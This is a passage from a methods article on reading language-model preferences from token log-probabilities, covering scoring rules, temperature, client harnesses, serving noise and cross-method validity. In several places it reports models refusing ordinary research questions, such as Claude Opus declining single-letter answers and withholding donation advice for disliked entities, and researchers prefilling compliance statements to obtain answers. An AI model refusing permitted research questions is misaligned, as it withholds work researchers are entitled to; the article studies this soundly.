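In the truncation example, the probabilities sum to 0.30 for continuing and 0.20 for stopping, so the share for continuing is 0.60. If the researcher averages the log-probabilities instead, the four "stop" words count as one word with a probability of 0.05. The log-odds become ln(0.30 / 0.05) = 1.79 and the share becomes 0.86. The model appears to favour continuing more strongly only because its probability of stopping is split across four words.

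Averages are also sensitive to rare words. In the running example, "continue", "Continue" and "proceed" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and "stop", "Stop" and "quit" have probabilities of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. Averaging the log-probabilities gives the "continue" set a share of 0.57, close to the 0.60 from summing the probabilities. If the researcher adds "persist" to that set and the model gives it a probability of 0.00001, the sum hardly changes, but the average falls so far that the share drops to 0.12 and the model appears to prefer stopping.

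Summing favors longer lists, but rare words do not distort the result, so summing is the better choice for determining which answer the model would give.

### Answers longer than one token

If the answers are phrases, a researcher can score each one by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Because every token adds a number that is zero or negative, longer answers tend to get lower totals. A one-word answer has a further advantage, because the probability of "stop" includes every reply that starts with that word, such as "stop here". Including the end-of-reply token in each answer's score would remove this advantage.

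Gu and colleagues list four ways of handling length. A researcher can use an answer's total log-probability unchanged, divide it by the number of tokens, divide it by the number of characters, or subtract the answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt, as Holtzman and colleagues proposed. In an invented example, the tokens of "keep working on it" have log-probabilities of −2.5, −1.0, −0.6 and −0.3, and "stop" has a log-probability of −2.0. After the neutral prompt, the two answers have total log-probabilities of −9.0 and −7.5, respectively.

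| Scoring rule | "keep working on it" | "stop" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −4.40 | −2.00 | "stop" |
| Divided by tokens (4 and 1) | −1.10 | −2.00 | "keep working on it" |
| Divided by characters (19 and 5, with the leading space) | −0.23 | −0.40 | "keep working on it" |
| Neutral baseline subtracted | 4.60 | 5.50 | "stop" |

Only the totals are log-probabilities of the answers. They differ by 2.4, so the model is about 11 times as likely to produce "stop". The scores per token differ by 0.9, which would imply that the model chooses to continue 71% of the time, but it would not do so under any ordinary sampling rule.

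Dividing by the number of tokens can overcorrect. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, studied small language models choosing between verb forms such as "admire" and "admires". For some verbs, the plural form was one token and the singular form two. After the early stages of training, the singular form of these verbs always had the higher log-probability per token, whether the subject was singular or plural. When scored by total log-probability, the models improved on both kinds of subject. Michaelov and Arnett conclude that dividing by token count "appears to be too strong".

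Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can favor a word that is split into more tokens, probably because the end of a word is easy to predict from its beginning. If the plural form is one token with a log-probability of −6, and the singular form is two tokens with −7 and −0.5, the plural's total is higher by 1.5. Averaging divides the singular's total by two, although the second token lowered that total by only 0.5. The singular then scores −3.75, which is 2.25 higher than the plural.

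The average log-probability per token also depends on how a model's vocabulary divides words. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "beehive", which is one token in some vocabularies and two in others. If the whole word has a probability of 0.01 in both cases, its score per token is −4.6 with one token and −2.3 with two. In the paper's experiment, which compared nine models' sentence probabilities with human judgments, dividing by token count barely affected the differences between models. But all the sentences had eight words, so their lengths varied less than those of "stop" and "keep working on it".

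Dividing a log-probability by the number of characters gives a score that does not depend on how the vocabulary splits the answer into tokens, but it favors longer answers. On a test with yes-or-no answers, Gu and colleagues found that this rule gave some models slightly higher scores, which they attribute to "yes" having one more letter than "no". The effect is larger for "continue" and "stop", which have nine and five characters with the leading space. If "continue" has a probability of 0.20, "stop" scores higher only if its probability is above about 0.41.

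Gu and colleagues recommend different rules for different tests, based partly on which rule gave the highest accuracy across 15 models. They subtract a baseline where the answers contain unusual phrases, but leave single-word answers such as "yes" and "no" uncorrected, arguing that a capable model should be able to produce these common words without help. That is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but a preference study has no accuracy score to guide the choice of rule, and even a small bias toward "yes" could be as large as the preference being measured.

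Lettered options avoid the length problem because each answer is a single token, but the model must be able to use the format. The eight weakest models that Gu and colleagues tested scored close to chance on a difficult science test with lettered options, but above chance when the researchers scored the answer texts instead. Stronger models did better with letters. A researcher who uses letters for both weak and strong models may therefore mistake a weak model's inability to use them for indifference between the options.

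### Temperature and sharpness

The temperature setting controls how varied a model's output is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. This also divides the log-odds between two tokens by T.

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-odds between two tokens, for example from 0.41 to 0.81, which raises the more likely token's share from 0.60 to 0.69. Temperature never changes which of the two tokens is more likely, but it can change which of two sets of words has the higher total, because it acts on each word before the researcher adds up the probabilities.

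| Temperature | Share, one word at 0.30 against one at 0.20 | Share, one word at 0.30 against four at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Raising the temperature shifts probability from the option with a single high-probability word to the one with many less probable words. With these numbers, the preference reverses at a temperature of about 1.3. Two studies that use the same model and prompt can therefore get different preferences if one samples replies at one temperature and the other reads log-probabilities at another.

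Researchers also need to know whether an interface reports probabilities before or after it applies the temperature. Zhu and Zhang set the temperature to 0, which would put all the probability on one token, but they still received graded probabilities for both labels, so the service must have computed them before applying the temperature.

Models also differ in sharpness (how strongly they concentrate their probability), even at the same temperature. Training on human feedback can concentrate a model's answers on a dominant view. When Santurkar and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, a model trained this way, about Joe Biden, it gave him an approval rating of more than 99%. In one comparison, they allowed for this by sharpening the human answers with a temperature of 0.001, which put nearly all the weight on the most common answer.

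If one model gives log-odds of 0.41 for continuing and another gives 0.81, the second may have a stronger preference, or its output probabilities may be sharper in general. A general difference in sharpness is enough to explain the result if the second model's log-odds are also about twice as large on other questions, but not if they are twice as large only when the question is about continuing.

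Another option is to express one effect in units of another, which cancels any scale factor they share. In Mohammadi's example with Muse Glimmer, a $150 price increase moved the log-odds by 3.25, and ten changes of wording moved them by 0.50. If the effect of a price increase is proportional to the size of the increase, the new wording was worth about $23. At half the temperature, both effects would double and the result would still be $23. The conversion does not correct for interactions between wording and price, which Mohammadi also found.

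### Decisiveness and the access harness

Some studies measure how firmly a model commits to its values by how concentrated its answers are, a form of response determinism (the tendency to give the same answer each time). *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) shows that such a measure can depend on the access harness (the client software, hidden instructions and settings through which a researcher reaches the model).

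Researchers gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each and collected 40 single-letter answers per dilemma, swapping the option labels for half of them. Their index is the average of 2 × |P − 0.5| over all dilemmas, where P is the proportion of answers that favour one option. The index is 1 if a model always chooses the same option within each dilemma, and 0 if its choices are evenly split in every dilemma. If P is 0.60 in every dilemma, the index is 0.20.

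| Model and access | Concentration index | Dilemmas with the same majority letter in both label orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, subscription client | 0.34 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct interface | 0.66 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning enabled | 0.64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, client with a small output budget | 0.06 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning enabled | 0.63 | 22% |

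Through the subscription client, Opus tended to give the same letter on most dilemmas, whichever option the letter stood for. In one case it answered "B" in all 20 trials with each label order, which makes P exactly 0.50, the same value as for a model with no preference. This may be why its commitments seemed fairly weak. On the seven dilemmas where its answers followed the content, the index was 0.62.

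Across the nine models, the index and the proportion of such letter-bound dilemmas correlated at −0.986. Won and colleagues warn against giving this number much weight, because a dilemma answered by letter contributes almost nothing to the index by construction. Chance also produces some of these cases. An indifferent model would have the same majority letter in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas, so Won and colleagues treat the 50% they found for Claude Sonnet 5 as inconclusive. The changes between access routes are stronger evidence, since the model stayed the same. They do not regard the reading with reasoning enabled as the model's true value.

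To find out whether hidden instructions could cause such changes, the researchers added a typical system prompt for an AI agent to the direct interface. This changed P by an average of 0.17 in Opus and 0.13 in Sonnet. Opus had also refused to answer with a single letter in 85 of 720 replies, and adding the prompt ended these refusals. Opus 4.8 has no user temperature setting, so the researchers could not have changed its temperature by accident. Their prompt did not reproduce the answers Opus gave through the subscription client, so the exact cause of that difference is still unknown.

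The results varied by model and client. GPT-5.5 gave nearly identical answers through its usual client and the direct interface, with an average change of 0.008, but a third client changed them by about 0.25. In the original comparison, the researchers reached most companies' models through a different type of client, so a difference between companies could have been a difference between clients. One ranking held, with Claude Haiku 4.5 more concentrated than Opus 4.8 through the subscription client, through the direct interface and with reasoning enabled.

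Won and colleagues counted sampled letters, but a model's tendency to favor one letter distorts averaged preference shares in the same way, as the label-swap example shows. When reasoning is enabled, a first-token readout no longer captures the answer, so the model is hard to compare with one that answers immediately.

### Repeating the same request

Even with a fixed harness, an online service may return different probabilities for the same request. Zhu and Zhang measured this for their "A" or "B" judgments by repeating the same questions during one run. The share, averaged over both assignments of the labels, typically changed by 0.007. In 5% of cases it changed by more than 0.08, and the largest change was 0.167, enough to turn a share of 0.60 into 0.43. Some of their readings were close to 0 or 1, where even a large change in log-odds barely affects the share, so a reading near 0.60 may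 be less stable than the typical change of 0.007 suggests.

Small changes matter more when a researcher ranks options by their shares. Zhu and Zhang ranked four solutions to each problem, and the rankings from the first and second readings had a median correlation of only 0.40. The shares had hardly changed between readings, but the closest two solutions typically differed by 0.0000000003. No realistic number of repeated readings would have put those two in a meaningful order.

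In another experiment, they asked a model to rank ten candidates and sent the same 100 requests again the next day. Only 78 of the rankings were identical. This makes two-way choices look less stable than they are, because a ranking counts as different even if only two candidates swap places. The top candidate was the same in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates were in the same order.

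A later test found that the service was about as inconsistent over a few hours as overnight, so Zhu and Zhang's original name for the inconsistency, "overnight drift", was wrong. With five rounds of requests on each of two days, typical agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days. A second test over five days found the same pattern, although one day was noticeably less stable than the others. Services from four providers had typical same-day agreement between 74% and 88%.

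One probable cause is that servers process many users' requests together, and rounding can depend on how many are processed at once. The batch effect in one of Mohammadi's models fits this. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server with software designed to remove the effect. Among well-formed replies, repeated rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Load can therefore cause inconsistency of this size, but this test doesn't show that it did so in the commercial services.

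Such changes can happen even when the model name stays the same. An undated name may later refer to a different model, and a dated name fixes the model but not the system that runs it. Some services return a fingerprint, a code meant to identify that system, but it did not predict stability in Zhu and Zhang's tests. OpenAI's service returned 19 fingerprints in one day, and requests with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than the rest. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet only 88% of the rankings matched. Researchers who use such a service can estimate the noise by repeating unchanged prompts among the experimental ones. If the share for an unchanged prompt varies by 0.05, a difference of 0.03 between two single readings is not evidence that a preference changed.

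## Does the ratio agree with written answers and behaviour?

Even a perfectly repeatable reading describes only one token position in one reply. If a share of 0.60 for continuing reflects a stable tendency, the model should also favour continuing when it writes a full answer, when the question is in another format, and when it has to act. Of these, the written answer is closest to the original reading, and the evidence on it is the oldest.

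### Older chat models

In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues asked six chat models 414 opinion questions, ten times each, with the options in a new order every time. They took the most probable option letter at the first position as the readout. Then they let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify which option the model had chosen. The classifier matched human labels on 99% of test replies. They treated refusal as a separate answer and counted a mismatch whenever the readout and the reply differed.

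In the Llama 2 family, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, since the smallest model declined about half of the questions, but many others had nothing to do with refusals.

A knowledge test can show which of the two measures is at fault. The table gives results on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. The Gemma figures come from the follow-up paper, *Look at the Text*.

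| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

The written answers were more accurate than the first-token readout in every row. Gemma's accuracy was close to chance on the first-token readout, but its written answers were right about half the time.

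The follow-up also compared how stable the two measures were when the options were reordered. It used the entropy of the answers over repeated shuffles, where lower entropy means more stable answers. Gemma scored 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by written answer, while Mistral scored 0.52 by both. The first-token readout was therefore much less stable than the written answer in Gemma, which has a high mismatch rate, and equally stable in Mistral, which has a low one. On the opinion questions in *My Answer is C*, written answers were also more consistent for most models, but refusals may explain part of this, because a model that always refuses is perfectly consistent.

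### Why a first token can differ from the answer

Some of the mismatch comes from where the letter appears in the response. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma usually began with "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space token, even when the prompt asked for a single letter. Reading the letter probabilities one or two tokens later made the results slightly more robust, but still less robust than the written answers.

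Suppose the first token is "Answer" with probability 0.98, "A" with 0.012 and "B" with 0.008. "A" then has 0.60 of the probability on the two letters. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.90 after writing "Answer:", it chooses "A" in only 0.012 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.11 of all replies. The ratio is correct for replies that start with a letter, but those are only 2% of the total. Chat training probably does little to make the order of those two small probabilities match the final answer.

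The prompt can also easily shift small probabilities of this kind. One prompt in *My Answer is C* demonstrated the format with a dummy question, whose options were called "Option 1" to "Option 3" and whose answer was "C". With this prompt, the readout from Llama 2 70B was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under an instruction to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

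The first token can also differ from the final answer when the model writes a substantial amount before it chooses. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a sentence about the drawbacks of stopping can change the probability of "stop" at the end. In that case, the first token and the final answer may both accurately reflect the model's conclusion at the time, which changed as it wrote.

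### Newer models, and models that reason

The models in these two papers date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones follow an answer format much better. Preambles can cause very few mismatches when nearly all the probability is on the two letters, as it typically was for Gemma 4 12B in Mohammadi's study and for the model in Zhu and Zhang's arithmetic test. But a high probability on the two letters does not show that the model would reach the same answer in its own words.

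In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute and still had to get around refusals to obtain enough answers. They started the replies of one company's models with a statement of compliance, and instructed the other company's models to begin with such a statement themselves. This raised the proportion of valid answers above 90%, but an answer that follows a promise to comply is not quite the answer the model would have given without it.

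A first-token readout cannot capture the answer of a model that reasons first. With reasoning enabled, Claude Opus 4.8 answered fewer of Won and colleagues' dilemmas by letter, but the drop was only three out of 18, which is too small to establish that reasoning weakens the label habit.

The format of the answer also matters in more recent models. In a small informal experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two tasks at a time from a list of twelve, ranging from inventing a deep-sea creature to engineering a lethal virus. In one version, the models replied in free text and another model identified their choice. In the other, they had to give a structured reply naming one of the options. On a scale where "Do nothing" is rated zero, each task's rating had the same sign in both formats, but its size often changed substantially.

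When they could reply freely, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disfavoured, which the structured format did not allow. The refusals made the free-text ratings of such tasks less precise, but some ratings differed between the formats by more than this uncertainty would explain. Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern with investments, where the order of a model's preferences was more stable than their strength.

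### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

Published studies of model preferences disagree, and Hung investigated how much of the disagreement comes from the measurement method. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, report coherent preferences, while a later study of trade-offs written for AI systems found them in only 10.4% of the model-category combinations it tested. The two studies used different models, outcomes and prompts, so nobody could tell which difference was responsible. Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and varied only the measurement method.

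The 15 outcomes all bear on the welfare of models, and include shutdown, memory across conversations, human oversight and leaving a distressing interaction. Eight models from eight developers faced each of them through five instruments:

- a forced choice between two described states, in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues;
- a numerical ramp, in which the model must collect points but one option also carries a cost, and the score is the level of cost at which it gives up the points;
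- a ramp with the same structure that describes the levels in words;
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another;
- a request to predict which of two outcomes it would choose.

With five repeats, this came to 11,400 scored answers. The models answered at a temperature of 1 with reasoning left on. The study scored their written answers, so it contains no log-probabilities. It is still relevant to token ratios, because a first-token readout usually relies on the same kind of forced-choice prompt.

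Hung put all the scores on a common scale and divided their variance among its possible sources. This approach, called generalisability theory, treats the instrument as one of those sources instead of assuming it has no effect.

| Source of variance | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A ranking common to all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Model and outcome | A model's own departures from that ranking, whatever the instrument | 2.7% |
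| Instrument and outcome | An instrument's effect on the ranking, the same for every model | 29.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome | Departures specific to one model on one instrument | 18.6% |
| Repeats | Differences between identical requests | 31.1% |

Differences between models' rankings that persist when the instrument changes account for 2.7% of the total variance, and differences that change with the instrument account for 18.6%. The headline figure is the changing part as a share of the two combined, 18.6 / (18.6 + 2.7), or 87.6% when calculated before rounding.

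Noise would make this figure positive even if all five instruments measured the same thing, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which a single ranking per model produced all the answers. The figure averaged 27.8% in these simulations, stayed below 36.5% in 95% of them and never exceeded 44.2%. The real figure stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when he removed one instrument or one model at a time, or when he removed four outcomes that did not fit the verbal ramp well.

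The generalisability coefficient turns the same shares into a measure of reliability. It estimates how much of the variance in a model's measured profile would reappear with a new set of instruments and repeats:

coefficient = M / (M + I/n + E/(nr)),

where M is the variance that stays with the model, I the variance specific to a model on one instrument, E the variance between repeats, n the number of instruments and r the number of repeats. With Hung's values of 0.0279, 0.1963 and 0.3279, five instruments and five repeats give 0.348. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

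The coefficient for one instrument and a single repeat is 0.051, and Hung applies this figure to the published studies that use one instrument. The figure is too low for studies with many repeats, but even unlimited repeats would only remove E and raise the coefficient to 0.124. Collecting more answers to the same prompt therefore cannot solve the problem.

### What the 87.6% covers

Hung's percentage concerns differences between models. The five models in his main analysis ranked the outcomes similarly, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, so there were few differences to measure. Either similar models or poor instruments can therefore produce a low coefficient.

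A researcher who only wants to know how one model ranks the outcomes can also count the shared ranking as signal. On Hung's variance figures, the coefficient would then be about 0.65 with five instruments and five repeats, and about 0.27 with one instrument. Both are higher than the corresponding values for differences between models (0.348 and 0.096), but the coefficient for a single instrument is still low.

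Reliability also varied widely between outcomes. The separate coefficients were 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. They were zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory across conversations and leaving a distressing interaction. Leaving a distressing interaction is close to the running example. Its zero means that the study could not distinguish differences between the five models' attitudes from noise, which would also result if all five wanted to leave equally strongly.

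Only closely related instruments agreed. Across the 15 outcomes, forced choice correlated at 0.99 with the models' predictions of their own choices, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86 with each other. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung had to write the favourable half of the verbal ramp himself and cannot fully rule out that he oriented its scores the wrong way. With only 15 outcomes, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 even when the measured one is 0.01, so a near-zero result for any single pair doesn't establish that the two instruments are unrelated.

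The ramps may also measure how much weight a model gives to instructions, because the prompt includes an instruction to collect as many points as possible. A model could strongly reject an outcome in a forced choice and still accept it on the ramp because it gives more weight to that instruction than to avoiding the outcome.

Missing answers limit the result further. The method needs a score in every cell, so Hung had to leave Hermes, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.1 out of the main analysis, which left five of the eight models. Hermes hit the length limit on 32.4% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the scored questions and gave an exchange rate of exactly zero every time it answered the exchange-rate questions. Llama 3.1 had fewer missing answers.

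Hung did the study alone in an August 2026 research sprint, and it is a preprint. He designed an instrument based on behaviour but did not build it, so all five scores come from the models' answers. The finding that the instrument matters a great deal is well supported for these five models, but the exact percentage would probably change with other models, outcomes or prompts.

### Preferences that hold across methods

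Slama and colleagues found far more agreement. They had each model compare all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities to which a user might donate money, five times each, with the order balanced. From these choices they computed Elo ratings, which rank chess players by wins and losses. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities directly by preference. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in all five models.

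Ratings derived from the models' advice to users correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98 when users asked which of two entities to support, and at 0.80 to 0.91 when they asked how to divide $100,000. Without the compliance statements, the models also more often refused to give donation advice when it involved entities they liked less.

These results don't contradict Hung's. Paired choices and direct rankings both elicit the model's preferences explicitly, so they are closely related, as are his forced choice and self-prediction. Asking which of two entities a user should support is nearly the same as asking which one the model prefers. Dividing $100,000 is a stronger test because the answer has a different form, and the correlations there were somewhat lower.

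Slama and colleagues also asked the models to rank the entities alphabetically. They did so almost perfectly, which shows that they can rank a list, and the alphabetical order did not correlate with their preferences. The alphabetical test does not rule out an advantage for well-known names, which could raise an entity's position in all of these tests. But an entity's reputation may be a legitimate reason to recommend it, so familiarity is hard to separate from content here.

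### From answers to actions

The link was much weaker when the models had to do a task to benefit a preferred entity. In one test, Slama and colleagues told the models that a user would donate prize money to a named entity if they answered a reading quiz correctly. Two of the five models answered more accurately for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64, and two showed no relationship. The fifth tended to answer less accurately for entities it preferred, but the evidence for this was weaker on the larger set of questions. Even the clear effects were tiny. For one model, accuracy ranged from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

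No model showed a significant effect on longer tasks, which required tools such as a web search. These tests compared only ten entities per model, so they could have missed a small difference.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* offered models the outcomes they had rated highly as a reward for good work. In every task and model, output quality was no better than when the models were offered a disliked outcome or nothing. Directly urging the models to do well did change output quality, so the tasks could register a change in effort.

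Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may push them to do well whoever benefits, which would leave little room for a preference to affect their performance. They also raise the possibility that the preferences are learned associations, consistent enough to order a list but too shallow to affect effort. In either case, researchers can use a measured preference to predict what a model will recommend much more confidently than how hard it will work.

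In *AI Revealed Preferences*, where models had to do the tasks they chose, they picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. This is consistent with choices that depend on a task's content. The models also favoured well-written prompts, and tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write without direction. These two findings are more ambiguous because both involve text to which a language model would assign high probability anyway, so a general advantage for probable text could contribute to the choice.

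Tagliabue and Dung first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, and collected the most frequent themes. They then let each model explore a virtual environment of four rooms, each with 20 letters to read and answer. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. They moved the letters to different rooms between sessions so that no set would always benefit from its room's position.

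The table shows the share of each model's reading that came from the room matching its interests, averaged over ten sessions. Equal interest in all four rooms would give 25%. In the cost condition, entering the preferred room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In the reward condition, visiting the preferred room earned 2 coins and visiting the criticism room earned 20.

| Model | Free choice | With costs | With rewards |
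|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

The interests that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 stated matched their free choices, but 3.7 Sonnet's did not. Opus 4 still favoured its preferred room when that was expensive, whereas Sonnet 4 moved towards the criticism when offered rewards. The coins are hard to interpret as a price because the models never learned what the coins were for, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had none left when it had plenty.

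The topics a model names and the letters it opens could both reflect subjects that its training made likely. The choices would still count as preferences in the sense used here, because they followed the content from room to room. But the shared origin would be a problem for anyone who treated the stated interests as independent evidence of an inner state.

Agreement in the rooms also did not mean that the models' other self-reports were reliable. In a second experiment by Tagliabue and Dung, the models rated their own wellbeing on a 42-item questionnaire, where total scores could range from 42 to 294. Opus 4's average score rose from 178 to 204 when the prompt also asked it to put its reply in a code block.

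### Preferences in a model's activations

Researchers can also look for a preference inside the model by using a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from the model's internal activations. Here the formula is a weighted sum. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits probes for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to utilities derived from thousands of choices between tasks, then tests them on separate tasks and a separate round of choices.

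The probe reads the model's activations after a single task prompt. The prompt has no second option, letters or ordering, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting a bias towards "A" or the first option. It could still succeed by detecting the topic, since a probe that detects mathematics will do well if the model prefers mathematics tasks. To check this, the paper includes a text-encoder baseline, in which a separate model turns each task's text into a list of numbers and the researchers try to predict the same utilities from them.

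In an earlier experiment with this method on Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.82 for topics left out of the fitting. How much of this the content of the tasks appeared to explain depended on the baseline. A small text encoder reached only 0.35 on the left-out topics, while the base version of Gemma, before any chat training, reached 0.63, and a much larger text encoder came close to that. A good description of the task therefore accounts for much of the probe's success, but not all of it.

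The same experiment tested whether the probe's direction influences choices. Adding the direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it for the other changed how often the model chose the first task by about 17%, while random directions had almost no effect. But in a small sample, steering along the direction had no measurable effect on open-ended answers to questions such as "How do you feel?" When a prompt gave the model a sadistic persona, the probe's correlation with the model's choices fell to −0.16. The direction is evidence of a preference that the model has in its usual role and that appears mainly in its choices.

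### What agreement and disagreement prove

If two measures share a bias, the bias makes them agree more closely. Suppose each score is the sum of a preference with a variance of 1, a bias common to both measures with a variance of 3, and independent noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between the measures is (1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 1) = 0.80, although the preference accounts for only a fifth of each score's variance. Without the shared bias, the correlation would fall to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50, even though each score would measure the preference more accurately.

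Two measures can agree because they share biases. A first-token readout and a count of sampled letters from the same prompt share nearly all of their biases, so their agreement mainly confirms that the software works. A readout of "A" against "B" and a division of $100,000 in a written reply have different labels, layouts and scoring rules. If these two agree, the model's tendency to favour certain labels is unlikely to be the reason, but it could still be favouring a familiar name in both.

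Two measures can disagree because of noise alone. In the example without a shared bias, both track the same preference but correlate at only 0.50. Before concluding that two measures conflict, a researcher has to know how consistent each one is. Hung used repeats and simulated data to check this.

When noise is too small to explain the gap between two measures, they may be measuring different things. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to a general prompt, and its revealed preferences are the decisions it makes in a detailed scenario. Studies of people often find a gap between the two, which doesn't show that either measure has failed. If a model's log-odds favour continuing a conversation but it leaves most conversations when it can, the log-odds may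 accurately measure how it answers a question about continuing but poorly predict what it will do.

*STONIC* (2026), a method for profiling the values of language models, separately records how a model rates each response individually, which of two responses it chooses, and what it writes freely. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to one response, chose a different one in the paired comparison, and then wrote about safety and control. Averaging the three results would have hidden which task produced which value. If ratings predict choices across many situations, a researcher using *STONIC* can claim that they do, but not that they also predict what the model will write.

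## Which controls separate a preference from an artefact

No single control removes every error described so far, but a sequence of them can rule out most errors one at a time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that the human annotators whose judgments developers use to train models can pick one of two responses even when they have no preference. One answer under one condition therefore can't show whether an annotator has a preference, so the paper recommends varying the conditions and checking whether the answers stay consistent. Token probabilities have the same problem, because two sets of tokens always have a ratio, whether or not the model has a stable tendency to choose.

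### A procedure in nine steps

Steps 1 to 3 in the table require no extra prompts, and steps 4 to 6 require only new prompts. The later steps may require access to the model's activations, further training, or someone to judge written replies.

| Step | Artefact it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the word lists and scoring rule before seeing results | Words chosen because they give the expected answer | Incomplete or unequal lists |
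| 2. Read the full vocabulary where the weights are open | Errors from a truncated list | Probability on unclassified tokens |
| 3. Report a, b and m beside every ratio | An unnoticed loss of classified mass | How the unclassified replies would have ended |
| 4. Exchange labels and positions | A constant bias towards a letter or position | The answer words' own advantages, and biases that vary with content |
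| 5. Replace the answer words with synonyms | An advantage peculiar to one word | An advantage the synonyms share, and small differences in meaning |
| 6. Run neutral prompts, and questions with no real difference between the options | A lean that exists without any content | A lexical prior that changes with content |
| 7. Match each intervention with random ones of equal size | Effects that any disturbance of that size would have | A push towards the answer word instead of the option |
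| 8. Implant a known preference and try to recover it | A measure that cannot detect a preference | Whether natural preferences resemble the implanted one |
| 9. Compare with written answers | A first token that does not stand for the answer | Biases common to both, and what the model does when it has to act |

Where an interface returns only a short list of tokens, the truncation bounds have to replace step 2.

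### Choices to make in advance

Adding or dropping a few words can move the log-odds by more than the effect under study, and researchers have similar freedom in choosing the rules for the analysis. Before his main run, Hung recorded four predictions in the study's repository, each with the observation that would count against it. He also committed to reporting a null result if his main figure fell within the range of his simulations without an instrument effect. As he notes, this is not a public preregistration, because he did not deposit the records with a third party.

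The plan also needs a rule for missing answers. Hung screened eight models for refusals with 50 test questions. All eight passed, but three still returned too few usable scores for the main analysis. The usable share of answers was 71.9% when he asked for an exchange rate and 92.3% on the ramp with verbal levels. If a model tends to refuse when it dislikes an option, leaving out its refusals can make that option look more acceptable than it is.

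*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of transferring beliefs between versions of a model, follows the method of Mazeika and colleagues with a list of 500 items and normalises the answer probabilities before fitting utilities. Normalising removes the classified mass from the result, so researchers have to report it separately.

The study also randomises which item comes first, which is a weaker control than asking about each pair in both orders. Its 12,500 comparisons can cover at most about a tenth of the 124,750 possible pairs, and a pair compared only once appears in only one order. If position shifts the log-odds by 0.5, the result for that pair is wrong by 0.5 in one direction or the other. These errors tend to cancel in an item's overall utility, which is estimated from about 50 comparisons, but not in the result for a single pair.

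Always putting the preferred reply first is worse still, because a readout that always picks the first reply would then get every pair right. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tests whether a small separate network can predict from a model's internal states which of two replies a person preferred. The first version of the paper scored 8,552 pairs with the preferred reply always first. The current version repeats the measurement in both orders.

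### Questions with a known answer

For some controls, the researcher knows the correct result beforehand. If Options A and B describe the same task in the same words, the model cannot prefer one for its content, so any nonzero log-odds must come from the labels, the order or the layout. When the answers are words, the researcher can ask for "continue" or "stop" and state in the prompt that the model will carry on with the same task either way. As with neutral prompts, using several such questions is safer than using one.

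Random vectors show how any disturbance of a given size changes the ratio. But they are easy to outperform, because a random direction is seldom closely related to the answer words. Vectors built for other purposes are a stricter control. In the experiments by Shih and colleagues, the intended steering vector outperformed those vectors in Llama but not in Qwen.

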